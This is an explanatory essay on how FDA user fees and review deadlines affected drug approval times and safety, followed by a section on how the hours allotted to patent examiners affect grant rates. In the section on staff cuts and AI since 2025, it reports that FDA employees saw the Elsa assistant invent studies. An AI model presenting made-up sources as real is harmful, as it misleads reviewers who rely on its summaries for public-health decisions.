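The FDA paid no fine for missing a review deadline, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that tens of millions of dollars for reviewers' salaries depended on its record of meeting deadlines. That funding was at risk by April 1997, when the first law was about to expire. In *Testimony on Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA)*, Friedman (1997) told a House subcommittee that without some assurance of renewal by 1 July, the agency would have to start dismantling the programme and many reviewers would probably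 look for other jobs.

The 1997 renewal cut the standard deadline to ten months and also set time limits for helping companies during drug development. The FDA had to answer a request for a meeting within 14 days, hold the most important meetings within 60 days and write up the minutes within 30. This gave the extra staff a good deal more work. According to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), companies made 1,544 such requests in fiscal 1999, when reviewers handled 127 applications for new products.

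### What happened to staff and review times

By 2000 the FDA had 2,346 full-time equivalents working on drug and biologic review, 84 percent more than in 1992. The agency had recruited 1,023 people by the end of fiscal 1995, but so many others had left that the net gain was only 399.

The FDA cleared all the overdue applications on schedule, by July 1995. It approved 21 of the 34 overdue new drug applications, and companies withdrew or resubmitted another nine. Most of the 92 overdue items for biologics had been inactive, and companies withdrew 55 of them. Some of the backlog therefore probably required contacting the company more than reviewing the application.

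The FDA also reviewed new applications faster. It acted within 12 months on 93 percent of the new-product applications it received in fiscal 1994, up from 42 percent in fiscal 1990 and 1991. Between 1993 and 2001, the median time to approval fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs.

However, the share of standard drugs and biologics that the FDA approved in the first round of review fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001. The GAO explained that when reviewers finish close to the deadline, they may have no time to settle the remaining problems with the company. They can still meet the deadline by sending a letter that lists the problems, after which the application goes through another round. Berndt and colleagues found that the slowest tenth of approvals took at least 42 months under the first law and 36 under the second.

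Some of the improvement came from shifting resources away from the FDA's other work. Between 1992 and 2000, drug and biologic review gained 1,069 full-time equivalents, while the rest of the agency lost 1,165. The spending floor was partly responsible. The FDA could not collect fees if its spending on drug review fell below the floor, so it spent more than the minimum to be safe. It also had to cover about $250 million in pay rises between 1994 and 2001 that Congress did not fund. FDA officials told the GAO that they had cut back on factory inspections and on reviews of generic and over-the-counter drugs.

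### How much of the improvement the fees explain

Approval times were already falling before the fees began, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the law's effect. Berndt and colleagues tried to correct for this with data on 662 approvals. They estimated the trend in approval times since 1979, allowed it to change once the fees began, and controlled for priority status and type of disease. Approval times had been falling by 1.7 percent a year. The law cut them by about 7.6 percent a year in its first five years and 3.6 percent a year in the next five. The average fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and would have been 20.4 in 2002 without the law. The law therefore accounts for 6.2 months of the 10-month drop, which they round to two-thirds.

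That share depends heavily on the earlier trend. In the FDA's 1995 report, the median fell from 29 months for 1987 to 21 for 1991, or nearly 8 percent a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 14 months by 1996 without the law. The FDA could hardly have kept up that pace with the same staff while applications for new products rose from 96 in fiscal 1993 to 126 in fiscal 1995. Still, two-thirds is probably closer to the top of the plausible range than to the bottom.

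Researchers also disagree about whether extra staff or deadlines shortened reviews. Olson found that before 1992 reviews took longer in years when the FDA's drug centre had more staff, and that the relationship reversed after the law. Controlling for resources and the number of applications, she estimated that the reform cut review times by 34 to 35 percent, which she attributes to the new incentives. But Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), who studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000, found that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. By Olson's count, the drug centre grew by 372 people between 1992 and 2000. At that rate, the growth would have shortened reviews by about 12 months, most of the fall she reports.

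Olson's model includes the number of applications but not their length or difficulty. If applications became harder to review in the 1970s and 1980s, review times could have risen along with staff numbers even though the added staff helped. The history supports a combination of the two explanations. A deadline without penalties or enough staff had failed for 30 years, and budget increases without a deadline had done little to speed up reviews. Better management also helped. In late 1993 the FDA began assigning each application to a team with a project manager and target dates, an inexpensive change that would have been useful under any budget.

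### Refusal to file, priority review and accelerated approval

The FDA could also save time by refusing to file an incomplete application, which means returning it within 60 days without a full review. The check takes a few hours and saves the many hours the agency would have spent asking for missing data. Refusals jumped in fiscal 1993, when the FDA began insisting on complete applications. By fiscal 1995 they were rarer than before the law because companies had learned what to send. Companies never resubmitted about a third of the refused applications.

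Refusing an incomplete application postpones its whole review. Patients wait while the company fixes the application, but some of that delay is missing from the statistics because the FDA's goals covered only complete submissions. Refusals also raise the approval rate among the remaining applications, which explains part of the rise from 56 percent before the law to a projected rate in the mid-60s.

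Priority review gives a faster decision to drugs that promise a real advance over existing treatments, which made up about 17 percent of the applications submitted from 1987 to 1994. Finishing a review in six months instead of twelve takes the same number of reviewer hours, so it needs twice as many people at any one time, who must be newly hired or moved from other work. While staff numbers were growing quickly, both priority and standard reviews could speed up. Between 1998 and 2001, however, the median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients rose from 13 months to 20, while the median for priority drugs stayed at 6. The FDA attributed the increase to repeated rounds of review, so priority review may not have caused it.

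In 2007 Congress created a voucher programme for priority review. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher for priority review of another product, and it may sell the voucher to another company. One voucher, from a later programme for rare childhood diseases, sold for $350 million in 2015. It moved the buyer's review deadline about four months earlier but did not improve the chance of approval.

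Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 with AIDS in mind, lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. This can save years of trials before approval, but it saves reviewers much less time because they still have to judge the first application and later read the confirmatory results, by which point doctors are already prescribing the drug.

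Many of the trials meant to confirm accelerated approvals run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 104 of the 278 applications granted accelerated approval since 1992 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. The FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023. A company with a drug on the market has little reason to hurry a trial that might lead to its withdrawal. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

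### Generic drugs and the law of 2012

Generic drugs, the cheaper copies that companies sell once patents expire, were a second test of using fees to expand review capacity. The 1992 fees could not pay for generic reviews, which the FDA had cut back partly to protect the fee programme. By 2012 more than 2,500 generic applications were waiting. The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments of that year raised about $300 million a year from manufacturers, and the FDA promised to act on 90 percent of the backlog by the end of September 2017.

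User fees also sped up reviews of generic drugs. Pink Sheet's *Generic User Fees* (2015) reported that officials said they were ahead of expectations. Auditors for Congress reported in 2017 that the average first review fell from 26 months for generic applications submitted in fiscal 2013 to about 14 months for those submitted in fiscal 2015. As with new drugs, a first review often ended in a list of problems instead of an approval, so generics did not reach pharmacies as fast as those figures suggest. This second success makes it harder to attribute the 1990s improvement to luck or an earlier trend. It also suggests that when Congress reserves money for one queue, another can grow until someone pays for more capacity there too.

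### Staff cuts, vouchers and AI since 2025

The FDA was performing fairly well as this period began. Its preliminary figures showed it meeting at least nine of its ten review goals for fiscal 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (October 2026) gave median approval times of 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority drugs.

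In spring 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but spare drug reviewers and inspectors. Reviewers, however, depend on other staff to schedule meetings, run computer systems and write guidance, and have to do some of that work themselves if those staff leave. If the FDA also cuts taxpayer-funded spending on drug review below the spending floor, it loses the right to collect the fees that pay for many of the reviewers who were spared. The next fee agreement provides for few new staff. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described it as the first in 30 years to become shorter, cheaper and "lighter on hiring".

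The agency had fewer staff, yet it promised some companies much faster decisions. In June 2025 it announced a national priority voucher that would cut a review from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two, and it named the first nine recipients that October. If a review needs the same number of hours, finishing in two months instead of ten takes five times as many reviewers at once. The agency could manage that for a handful of drugs but not for a large share of them. Ordinary priority review ranks drugs by what they may do for patients, while the new voucher can also reward a company for making drugs in the United States or lowering prices. Those may be good policies, but they don't show how urgently patients need a particular drug.

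The FDA hoped that AI would ease its shortage of reviewer time. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a language model, to summarise reports of side effects, compare product labels and write code. The following month CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies. A summary helps a reviewer only if checking it takes less time than reading the original. That is probably true when comparing two labels, because mistakes are easy to spot, but a reviewer judging a trial may have to read the full original anyway.

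AI that reads documents also can't inspect factories, and the Chamber names manufacturing and facility problems as a leading cause of rejections and delays, even for drugs with strong clinical data. The proposed fee agreement would let companies meet with the FDA about these problems three to six months before they apply. For drugs with such problems, an early meeting may save more time than another reviewer would.

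### The dispute over industry money

Fees covered 7 percent of the cost of drug review in fiscal 1993 and almost half by fiscal 2001. Industry funding later reached $760 million a year, according to the title of an article by a longtime critic, *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (Wolfe, 2014). Critics say that an agency that relies on companies for its payroll will find it hard to refuse them. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals* (Lurie, 2002) cites a 1998 survey by the consumer group Public Citizen, in which FDA physicians said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency had approved in the previous three years. The number is troubling, but reviewers and their managers can disagree under any system of funding, so blaming the fees would require a similar count from before 1992.

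Defenders answer that companies pay for a timely decision, whether or not it is an approval. The opening speaker at a 2002 House hearing said that paying the fee "in no way guarantees approval" (U.S. Congress 2002). The FDA adds in its white paper that a bank collected the money and that reviewers generally did not know how much any company had paid. Olson's research gives the defenders some support. Larger and more experienced companies got faster reviews before the law, but they lost that advantage in the first three years after it. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith also found that review times depended much more on the amount of money for staff than on its source.

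This is a good answer to the suspicion that companies buy individual approvals, but it does less to answer the charge that they help choose what the FDA spends its time on. Companies wanted faster reviews, and for ten years the fees could pay for review but not for monitoring patients after approval. The 2002 renewal first allowed the fees to fund wider safety work, with about $71 million planned over five years. By then the GAO was calling for stronger monitoring of drugs already on sale. Carpenter and colleagues later linked approvals made just before a deadline to more safety problems.

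The industry also helps negotiate the goals each time the law is renewed. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 the FDA published proposed goals for fiscal 2028 to 2032 (RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*), and in November a senior official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). Congress could keep the deadlines but end the dependence on industry fees by paying the same reviewers from taxes. The FDA would then have to defend those salaries in every annual budget, against the same pressures that left it short of reviewers before 1992.

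## What deadlines did to the quality of drug reviews

The FDA's deadlines brought its decisions forward by months, and critics asked whether reviewers were missing dangers in the rush. Drug approval is one of the few kinds of official review where researchers can check for this, because every application has a known arrival date, deadline and approval date. If a drug later proves dangerous, the response is usually public too. The FDA may add a black-box warning, the most serious kind, to the drug's label, or the drug may leave the market.

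### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time. For priority drugs, these were months 5 and 6 of the review. For standard drugs, they were months 11 and 12, or months 9 and 10 after Congress shortened the deadline in 1997.

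Fourteen percent of the drugs approved close to the deadline later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 percent of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. CTV News named the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra among the drugs with safety problems. Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Bextra followed in 2005.

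The FDA quickly published its own statistics. CTV News reported that these also showed more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but that the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said the FDA did not approve drugs until it was ready and could always refuse if it doubted their safety. That summer the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, with Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, challenged the study in a letter to the journal. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA had missed many as well. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo.

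In the corrected figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) had a serious safety problem, against 5 percent of the 226 others (about 11). The original figure for the others was 3 percent, which would have been about seven drugs, so the missing warnings explain nearly all of the change.

There were so few cases that, by a simple significance test, six or seven more problems among the 226 drugs approved away from the deadline would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Among these drugs, the FDA counted 19 with new boxed warnings and six that were withdrawn, so at least 19 had a problem, whereas Carpenter had found about 11. The agency may also have counted more warnings among the deadline drugs, so its higher count doesn't refute him. But the strength of the 2008 result depended on whose list of warnings was right.

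### Approvals in the deadline month

Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with new co-authors and more data. They first examined when drugs were approved, using 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the hazard of approval, meaning the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it has not already done so. They allowed for the size of the FDA's drug centre and for differences between the 50 largest companies.

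They expected the hazard of approval to peak at the deadline and then fall. An application that has missed its deadline can no longer help the agency meet its annual goal, so reviewers have less reason to hurry it. The table shows the hazard of approval for standard drugs relative to the model's baseline of 1.

| Month of review | 12-month deadline (submitted 1993–1997) | 10-month deadline (submitted since 1997) |
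|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain by differences in the drugs themselves. Priority drugs, with a six-month deadline, had a ratio of 17.5 in month 6, against 2.1 in month 4 and 1.5 in month 8. There were no such peaks before 1993. The drop in approvals after the deadline was less consistent. Priority approvals stayed common in months 7 and 9, and under the ten-month deadline the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant.

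When approvals bunch at the deadline, that does not prove reviewers rushed, since people often finish work on the day it is due. A reviewer who takes all ten months may have been more careful than one who stops at seven. Under the ten-month deadline, the FDA approved no standard drugs in months eight and nine. Reviewers seem to have planned to finish in month ten, so a simple application may have waited as long as a difficult one.

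### Warnings and withdrawals among 337 drugs

To find out whether the timing of approval affected safety, Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They again compared approvals in the last two months before the deadline with all others, but this time they adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of drugs already available for the same condition. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

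| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio, near-deadline approvals against others | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company dropped a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Near-deadline drugs also drew about 70 percent more safety alerts, among drugs approved since 1996.

The 3.27 is an odds ratio, although the article at one point describes it as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 5 percent of ordinary drugs get a new black-box warning, their odds are 0.05 divided by 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 3.27 gives odds of 0.172, which is a probability of 14.7 percent, or 2.9 times the 5 percent. If 20 percent of ordinary drugs got a warning, the same odds ratio would raise the figure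 to 45 percent, or 2.25 times as high.

The two measures are close for rare events such as safety withdrawals, so the wording matters less than the small number of cases. The FDA's list had six withdrawals among the 226 drugs approved away from the deadline, and one or two more could change the ratio substantially. The interval from 1.5 to 32 is compatible with a modest or a very large increase in risk.

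The study offers some evidence of how deadlines might do harm. Reviewers settle a drug's label, including its doses and warnings, near the end of the review, which is also when the FDA consults its committees of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors were concerned about a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an outside committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved close to the deadline seemed even less likely to do so, but that result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

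### December, month-ends and holidays

Regulators also hurry to meet dates that no law sets. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 to the mid-2010s. December accounted for 15.1 percent of approvals in the United States and 21.1 percent elsewhere in the sample, compared with the 8.3 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. American approvals were also about 45 percent more common in the last third of a month than in either earlier third, though the last third is sometimes a day longer.

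Approvals surged before local holidays. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, and in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before the Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had that effect elsewhere. The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September, so an annual quota would have produced a peak in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials were trying to finish pending reviews before a break or a new year.

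Drugs approved in December later drew about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than drugs approved for the same disease in other months of the same year. Drugs approved at month-ends drew about 24 percent more reports in the United States and 8 percent more in the European Union. Workload seems to matter too. In years when December's share of all approvals was nine percentage points higher, drugs approved in the United States that month drew about 10 percent more reports each.

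These reports come from doctors, patients and manufacturers, who may be wrong about the cause, and a widely used drug will get more of them even if it is safe. For American drugs, Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size and still found the excess. The American December result is weak, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance when they compared drugs for the same disease in the same year, but the European one is stronger.

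### Could difficult drugs explain the pattern?

A drug with worrying trial results raises more questions, so its review may run closer to the deadline. If that drug later harms patients, the cause may be the drug itself rather than the deadline. In a study of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved in under 200 days had fewer later safety problems, which fits this explanation. The researchers suggested that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety (KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*). But they also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. The deadline for priority reviews is six months, or about 183 days, so the under-200-day group includes priority drugs that the FDA approved right on time.

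Difficulty alone also fits poorly with Carpenter and colleagues' comparison. Their comparison group included the drugs that missed the deadline, many of which had presumably been harder to review than those that met it. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these late approvals should have raised the rate of problems in that group. Extra rounds of review could have made the late drugs safer, but that would mean that more time helps. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after similar periods before 1992, when there was no penalty for lateness, and got similar results. They matched drugs on their recorded characteristics too, but matching can't account for a reviewer's private unease about a drug, because nobody recorded it.

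The December surge is useful here because the time of year has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not been under review for unusually long, which suggests that officials were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. In the United States, drugs with December deadlines had no more adverse reports than others, so companies do not seem to have timed risky applications to come due when reviewers were busy. The excess appeared only among drugs that the FDA approved that month.

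The main later challenge came from inside the FDA. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs submitted from late November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 30 of them had received new boxed warnings and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Neither outcome was associated with how close to the deadline the FDA had approved the drug. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely to get a new boxed warning, but Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, quotes the explanation that doctors accept "a greater degree of inherent risk" in treatments for more serious conditions.

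Nardinelli, one of the five researchers, had signed the 2008 rebuttal, so the study was not disinterested. Its strengths were its access to the FDA's internal records and its long follow-up. But it left out every drug submitted under the first law, when the deadlines were new and the agency was still training many of its reviewers. A real effect in those years could have faded later. With so few withdrawals, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

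Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers may not have been able to see these dangers in the applications. If so, reviewer time was not the binding constraint, and longer trials or better monitoring after approval would have helped more than a later deadline. But the study tested features that are easy to quantify, such as the size of a clinical trial. An experienced reviewer with another month might notice an odd pattern in the side effects or insist on a clearer warning, and such data would capture neither.

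Woodcock's point that the FDA can always refuse also has some merit. A letter listing problems meets the deadline just as an approval does, so a tired reviewer could delay a drug instead of approving it. Cohen and colleagues explain why officials might still lean towards approval. The public can count approvals at once, while harm takes years to appear, and companies and patient groups object loudly to a rejection. A reviewer may also be right to approve a drug but rush the work on its label.

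The bunching is well established. Haste probably caused at least some of the extra safety problems, since they appear around both legal and unofficial deadlines, but the effect is likely smaller than the 2012 odds ratios suggest. Those ratios come from few cases, and the FDA's later data did not reproduce them.

### Faster access against safety

Even if drugs approved near the deadline were more dangerous, that would not show that the 1992 law did more harm than good. Comparing drugs approved before and after the law gives a rough idea of the overall change. FDAnews reported that the earlier drugs had a 21.2 percent chance of receiving a black-box warning or being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 26.7 percent for the later ones. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, the study behind those figures, could not establish that the law caused the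 increase. Better monitoring would lead to more warnings even if drugs were no more dangerous, and the mix of drugs had also changed.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) compared the benefit and harm of earlier approval in years of life. Using drug sales, they estimated that earlier approval was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they counted every drug submitted in the law's first ten years that later left the market for safety reasons. They assumed that the law had caused all of these withdrawals and that the drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years of life, so on their figures the benefit was at least 2.5 times the harm.

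The gain in years of life was converted from an economic value, not measured by counting patients who lived longer. It depends on how well sales reflect a drug's worth, which is doubtful when insurers pay and doctors choose. The estimate of harm is deliberately extreme for withdrawn drugs but omits drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. Philipson and Sun's estimate in dollars shows a narrower margin between benefit and cost. They valued faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion and put the cost in safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so the lowest benefit only just exceeds the highest cost.

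Cohen and colleagues reached a much more alarming figure for the December surge alone. American and European regulators approved about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved in another month had about 1,200 adverse reports. An extra 20 percent for each December drug comes to roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6 percent of American reports involved a death, so the extra reports imply about 1,400 deaths for each year's approvals. Other assumptions raised that total to as many as 9,000. If each death cost ten years of life, the years lost at 1,400 deaths a year would pass Philipson's upper limit in about four years.

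The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different things. Cohen's calculation includes Europe and drugs that never left the market, and it counts every extra reported death as caused by haste. Since a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused the death, the figure of 1,400 is better read as a sign that the harm could be large than as a count of victims. Carpenter and colleagues were more cautious with similar American reports, and did not try to link deadlines to higher rates of adverse effects, because nobody can be certain that a drug caused a particular death.

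The law probably helped patients overall, because it made useful drugs available months earlier, and that gain exceeds even pessimistic estimates of the harm from withdrawn drugs. Still, some of the people it was meant to help came to regret the push for speed. One AIDS activist said "We have arrived in hell" and complained that drugs with known toxic effects had reached patients without rigorous evidence that they worked. Philipson's estimate covers the whole law, though, including the reviewers its fees paid for. The FDA could keep those reviewers, and most of the speed, while putting less pressure on the last weeks of a review.

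### Smoothing approvals and reviewing some again

A grace period could relieve the pressure. In the corrected 2008 figures, 88 of 314 drugs, or 28 percent, won approval close to the deadline. Giving each of them another month would add only about eight or nine days to the average review, a small part of the roughly six months that the law saved. But reviewers might then rush to meet the end of the grace period instead. Carpenter and colleagues note that the FDA had already begun to follow its review goals less strictly in March and April 2008.

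Cohen and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is to smooth regulators' output with a rule that no month may have more than twice the average number of approvals in the previous 11 months. On the average figures, this would change nothing in the United States, where December's 15.1 percent of annual approvals is just under twice the average for the other months. In the other countries combined, it would push about a third of December's approvals into the new year. Officials could also satisfy the rule by delaying approvals after finishing their reviews, which would make patients wait longer without giving any drug more review.

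Another proposal is a "holding tank" for drugs approved at busy times. Reviewers would look at these drugs again after the rush, perhaps in early January, before companies could sell them. This would make reviews more thorough, but it would also take reviewer hours. A tank that covered the last third of every month would hold up about 42 percent of American approvals, while one limited to December would hold up about 15 percent. The FDA could narrow the recheck further to December drugs that millions of people are likely to take, since a mistake in one of their labels would do the most harm.

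## Patent examiners and the hours allotted to each application

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after the application. The US Patent and Trademark Office employs about 8,000 examiners to decide which inventions qualify. It receives around 600,000 applications a year and grants about 300,000 patents, according to the legal review site Jotwell. An examiner spends only about 19 hours on each application, spread over two or three years of correspondence with the applicant.

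The Patent Office has a long queue, as the FDA did before 1992. Unlike the FDA, it sets in advance how many hours an examiner should spend on each application, so researchers can see how decisions change when the allotted hours change.

### How examiners spend 19 hours

An application describes the invention and lists "claims", which define what the applicant wants to own. It goes to an art unit, a group of roughly eight to fifteen examiners in the same technical field, where a supervisor assigns it to an examiner more or less at random. The examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents, articles and other public knowledge), decides whether the claims are new and not obvious, and sends the applicant a letter called an office action. The applicant usually has to narrow the claims or argue for them, and the examiner replies. The 19 hours cover all of this, often including an interview with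 the applicant's lawyer.

Showing that an invention is obvious takes an examiner the most work. The examiner often has to start with a document that covers part of the invention, find others that supply the rest, and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, whereas showing that an invention isn't new takes only one earlier document that already covers it.

Examiners work to a production quota. They earn one credit for the first office action and another when the case ends, either because they allow the patent or because the applicant abandons the application. Since 2010 they have also earned part of the credit for some steps in between. The patent office allots a set number of hours for every two credits and checks output every two weeks. The hours depend on the technical field and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. The table below, from Frakes and Wasserman's *Is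 the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), shows the hours for a complex field and a simple one.

| Pay grade | Artificial intelligence | Compound tools |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 hours | 19.7 hours |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 |
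| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 |

Most of these allotments dated from 1976, although the office gave everyone two extra hours in 2010. Around 2020 it revised the system again, adding time for applications with many claims or very long descriptions. The blog Patent Progress (2018) calculated that under the quota, a senior examiner of immunotherapy patents had about 12 hours for each office action, while a less senior one had almost 16.

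### Why a shortage of time favours a grant

The law presumes that an application meets the requirements for a patent. To refuse it, an examiner must find a ground for rejection and explain it in writing, but allowing it requires almost no explanation. If the examiner runs out of time before finding a document that would justify rejection, the applicant should get the patent.

The Patent Office therefore has two default rules. An application that no examiner has opened waits in the queue, as a drug application would, so a shortage of examiners makes applicants wait longer. Once an examiner has opened an application, the default is to grant it, so a shortage of hours per application lets more weak patents through.

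Examiners have complained for years about the hours allotted to each application. In a consultant's report that the patent office commissioned in 2010, one junior examiner spoke of "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right.

Time pressure can also produce bad rejections. In their 2017 study, Frakes and Wasserman thought this fairly unlikely, because replies to weak rejections take up more of an examiner's time later. But Jotwell reports that another of their studies found examiners issuing rushed, low-quality rejections as their quota deadlines approached, much as FDA approvals bunched at review deadlines. These rejections add rounds of correspondence but don't remove the bias towards granting, because applicants can answer a poor rejection, while nobody in the office argues against a poor grant.

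### Following examiners through their promotions

Each promotion cuts a patent examiner's hours per application by about 10 to 15 percent, so an examiner who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 has roughly half the original time. Senior examiners also grant more patents than junior ones. That could be because they have less time, but they also have more experience, and the people who stay at the patent office may differ from those who leave. The law professors Frakes and Wasserman separated these explanations by following the same examiners through their careers.

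They collected records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and matched them to the grades and experience of about 9,000 examiners. In simplified form, they estimated:

chance of a grant = examiner + year + pay grade + years of experience

The examiner term captures anything permanent about a person, such as a lenient temperament, and the year term captures changes that affect the whole office. The pay-grade term then shows how the same person's decisions change after a promotion. Because applications are assigned randomly, newly promoted examiners don't systematically receive better ones. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using two features that examiners can't influence, the size of the applicant and whether it had already filed abroad. Neither changed much with promotion.

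| Pay grade | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 3.8 percentage points | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The office granted 68 percent of the applications in the sample, so even the smaller estimate for GS-14 is a large change. That estimate is also more reliable, because most examiners leave the lowest grades within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an early promotion from the effects of other changes in an examiner's first year.

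The later grades allow a cleaner comparison because examiners stay in them for different lengths of time. More than a fifth of those at GS-14 stay there for at least eight years. Their grant rate jumps on promotion and then drifts down, and by the ninth year it is more than five percentage points below its level when they entered the grade. Experience on its own seems to make examiners stricter. Pay can't easily explain the jumps either, since grant rates don't climb when examiners get raises within a grade.

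Frakes and Wasserman also found that, between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the types of rejection examiners used, from an average of about 45 percent. Other kinds of rejection did not decline in the same way. The examiner's share of the prior art cited in granted patents fell by 5 points, or by 2 after adjusting for experience. This share is a crude measure of searching because it excludes applications the examiner refused.

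One test of the extra patents' quality used 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44 percent of these patents were also approved by both foreign offices. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those the same examiners granted at GS-7.

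The main rival explanation for the rise in grant rates after promotion is reduced supervision. Examiners with partial signing authority can send first office actions without a superior's approval, and GS-14 examiners can sign everything. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in oversight. Supervisors might have relaxed informally, and Frakes and Wasserman reply that examiners who were slacking would have no reason to cut back on obviousness in particular. However, examiners trying to save effort would drop the most laborious task first, which weakens that reply. Frakes and Wasserman's later work on drug patents has better evidence on this point.

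By one calculation, giving every examiner the hours allotted to a GS-7 would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. This figure uses the larger set of estimates, and the smaller set would give a reduction roughly half as large. The calculation also assumes that examiners with enough time usually make the right decision.

More hours for each application would slow the queue unless the office also got more money. If R is the yearly budget for examination, a the hours per application and h the cost of an hour, the number of applications the office can process is at most:

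x = R / (a × h)

If the budget stays the same, doubling the hours allotted to each application halves the number that examiners can review. Managers may prefer to protect that number, because a backlog is easy to count, while an invalid patent may go unnoticed for years. In its 2008 annual report, the patent office called reducing delays and the backlog its "biggest challenge".

### Secondary patents on drugs

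Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied drug patents, where a single weak patent can be very expensive. A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first and may later patent other features, such as the dose or a slow-release capsule. These "secondary" patents expire later and can keep cheaper generic copies off the market.

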